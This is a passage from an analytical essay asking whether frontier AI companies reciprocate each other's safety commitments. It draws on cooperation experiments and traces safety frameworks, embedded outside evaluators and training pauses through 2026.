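The chance of meeting again hardly affects whether beginners cooperate. It strongly affects experienced players, because they have learned that cooperation works in long games but not in short ones.

Exposure and advantage have effects of similar size. By the review's average estimates, raising *b* by 1.5 in the worked example would increase cooperation by about 2 percentage points in a player's first game and 5 in the fifteenth. Lowering *c* by 1.5 would increase it by about 3 and 6 points. The estimate for exposure in the fifteenth game is imprecise, so the small difference between the two effects is weak evidence that either is larger.

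Exposure can matter much more when it is very large. In two of the experiments, players had a seven-in-eight chance of another round. Advantage was fairly low in both, at one third of *a* − *d* in the first and one half in the second, but exposure was one third of *a* − *d* in the first and three and a half times *a* − *d* in the second. By the seventh game, 86 per cent of players in the first experiment opened by cooperating, compared with about a third in the second, although mutual cooperation could have lasted in both. This supports the earlier argument that lowering exposure is useful by itself if developers expect to meet again.

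Many players also reciprocate. The most common strategies were to always defect, to cooperate until the other player defects (Grim), and to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move (tit-for-tat). Together they accounted for most of the play in 15 of 17 experimental setups. Players whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with a new one.

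### From players to companies

Most of the percentages don't carry over to AI companies. Gächter and colleagues' online workers earned about $3 to $5 each, so generosity cost them little. A chief executive who gives up billions of dollars has to justify it to a board and investors, who may insist on something in return. The players also saw the exact payoffs, and in the repeated games they learned what the other player had done after every round. A developer has to estimate its own payoffs and may need months to find out that a rival has skimped on testing.

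Some of the differences favour cooperation. There are few frontier developers, and their leaders know one another and can explain their plans. Employees who care about safety can resign if their company neglects it. But laboratory players learned to cooperate by finishing one game and starting another, and frontier developers are still in their first long contest. If they resemble players in a first game, they may respond less to the prospect of future dealings than the theory predicts.

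The habit of answering what others do is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the exact stakes.

### How safety frameworks spread and weakened

A safety framework sets out how a developer will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Later in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

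| Company | Record |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published before Seoul; dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Published before Seoul; in April 2025 allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did without them |
| Google DeepMind | Published before Seoul; in February 2025 warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on others |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | Published by March 2025 |
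| xAI | Published a draft by the deadline; finished it in August 2025, three months later than it had promised |
| Mistral AI, Zhipu AI | Among those with no framework by March 2025 |

Publishing a framework also did not guarantee that a developer would follow it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its first safety report on the model, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is also hard to reconcile with those commitments, because the pledge not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model had no exception for careless rivals.

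A year after the deadline, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted 11 companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, many modelled on Anthropic's own. This is good evidence that companies copy each other's documents but weaker evidence that they reciprocate, because a company can publish a framework without spending more on safety.

The exceptions spread as well. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, extended this to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their own commitments more conditional within the next six months. All three may have noticed the same problem, but the sequence is what one would expect if companies also copy each other's weaker commitments.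 Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's latest revision as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding the risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Access for outside evaluators is a better test, because it demands more of a company than publishing a document. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

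Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would do the same. In the White House accord at the end of the month, companies including Google, Meta and xAI pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though "evaluator" can mean much less than what Amodei had promised.

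Negotiating the terms was harder. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers.

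METR was the only evaluator with that much access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. SecureBio reviewed only the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

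OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. If OpenAI was reciprocating, it offered less than Anthropic had.

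Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable agreements by early December. In August, before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had tried something different, a pilot that used cryptographically secure environments to make the results of proprietary tests more trustworthy (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). This could make a test score easier to believe, but it doesn't let an outsider see how a company trains its models or responds to warnings.

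Developers also gave outsiders some access before anyone had publicly promised it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). So Google and Meta were willing to admit outsiders for a limited exercise, and Anthropic's September commitment can't have been the reason.

### Whether anyone slowed when OpenAI did

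No rival appears to have announced a matching halt during either of OpenAI's two pauses. Anthropic carried on in August. About two months after OpenAI's second pause ended, Anthropic delayed training for its own security reasons.

These pauses are a poor test of whether rivals would join a slowdown. A competitor could see them as repairs to OpenAI's own systems rather than an offer to cooperate, and OpenAI did not make its restart depend on anyone's response. The second pause lasted only 11 days, which gave rivals little time to decide, and a quiet slowdown would not appear in the public record. Still, rivals did not treat OpenAI's pause as a reason to stop, even though two of them had similar break-ins to worry about.

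### Other reasons for moving together

Companies that adopt the same measure within a few weeks may be responding to the same events rather than to each other. There were many such events in September 2026. Berkowitz points out that the midterm elections were 51 days away when the heads of the leading developers called for a slower pace. Data centres were unpopular, and legislators were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to act on AI. Promising restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Coxon's resignation had made the danger front-page news, and several companies had discovered that their models could break into other people's systems.

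A company that keeps a safety framework now may be doing so only because California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act requires it. Those laws can't explain the first frameworks, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before either law's duties applied. But the British government had already pressed companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

Technical progress can also make rivals appear to copy one another. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for a new agent two months later. Each company said its models might be approaching a dangerous level of capability. Two developers with similar models would reach that point at about the same time even if they ignored each other.

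How strongly a rival's apparent response suggests reciprocity depends on how likely the rival was to act that way anyway. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had a 90 per cent chance of signing up evaluators if it was reciprocating, and a 70 per cent chance if it was responding only to the accord and public pressure. Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that OpenAI was reciprocating should raise that only to 56 per cent after seeing it sign them up. A response that required a greater sacrifice would be better evidence. If a rival had a 40 per cent chance of joining a long pause as a reciprocator but only a 5 per cent chance otherwise, seeing it join should raise the probability from 50 to 89 per cent.

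Critics doubt that the September promises will lead to much. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle the measures and publish them, independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the coordination needed for a slowdown was highly unrealistic. Companies have since signed agreements with evaluators, and some of the terms are public. This partly addresses Tabassi's concern, but each company still chooses its own evaluators.

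### Cheap measures and costly ones

If developers respond to exposure, they should copy a measure more readily when it costs little to adopt. The record so far fits this.

| Measure | Cost of going first | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a slowdown | Almost nothing | Three rival leaders agreed within nine hours |
| Publishing a safety framework | Some staff time | 11 companies followed |
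| Stronger biological safeguards | Extra computing and some lost customers | OpenAI added its own, but some rivals advertised looser filters |
| Employee-like access for evaluators | Risk of leaks and embarrassing findings | OpenAI gave narrower access after nine weeks |
| Refusing certain military uses | Up to $200 million and a quarrel with the government | OpenAI made a deal the same night, on terms it described as protective |
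| Pausing frontier work | Weeks of research and perhaps a lead | No rival announced a matching pause |

There are few cases, and the costs are rough judgments. Frameworks also had years to spread, while the evaluator agreements are weeks old. But the same pattern appears within one company's policy. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had already paid for and stopped promising to adopt much more expensive security unilaterally. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

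This pattern supports the view that cost matters, but it doesn't show that developers reciprocate. A company may adopt a cheap measure because it is worthwhile whatever its rivals do. As defined earlier, *k* is a measure's net cost whatever rivals do, and *m* is the extra loss from adopting it alone. If *k* = −1 and *m* = 0.5, the measure brings a net gain even when nobody else adopts it, so a developer has reason to adopt it without waiting for its rivals. If *k* = 1, the measure is a loss even when everyone adopts it, so a self-interested developer that chooses only once will refuse.

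A developer will adopt a measure between these extremes only if it expects its rivals to join. With *k* = −1 and *m* = 3, it loses 2 by adopting the measure alone but gains 1 by adopting it alongside them. Evaluator access may be such a measure, since it can earn a company trust from regulators and customers, but the first company to allow it risks being the only one whose failures an outsider reports. If Google DeepMind and Meta now admitted evaluators on similar terms without being legally required to, that would be better evidence of reciprocation than many more frameworks.

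### A record that would show reciprocation

To tell whether rivals reciprocate, an outsider would first need to know when and why each company decided to adopt a measure. Announcement dates can mislead, because a company may have planned a measure for months before its rival announced the same one. Board papers that discussed a rival's safeguard, and what the company would do if the rival lacked it, would be more informative. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare the decision dates if the companies let it publish them.

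A developer could also test directly whether its rivals reciprocate. It might admit evaluators for six months and promise to continue only if two named competitors had done the same by then. If the competitors ignored the offer for five months and admitted evaluators just before the deadline, the offer would be a more likely cause than general public pressure. The record should also include withdrawals. If one company ended evaluators' access and others then narrowed the access they gave, they were probably watching one another.

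A developer could help separate copying from shared pressure by adopting safety measures in a random order. Suppose it has six measures ready and draws lots to decide which to adopt next, one every two months. New laws and public alarm might push rivals towards any of the six, but would be unrelated to the order drawn. If rivals consistently adopted each measure soon after the developer did, and not before, that would be strong evidence of copying. Six measures at one company would be a small sample, so several developers would have to try it.

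The size of each response matters too. Suppose one of two developers raises the share of its computing that it spends on safety by 1 percentage point, and each then responds to the other's latest increase by raising its own share half as much. Their increases add up to 2 points, or to 10 if each response is nine tenths as large as the last increase. To tell these cases apart, companies would have to count safety computing in the same way, and so far only Anthropic has published even a single week's share.
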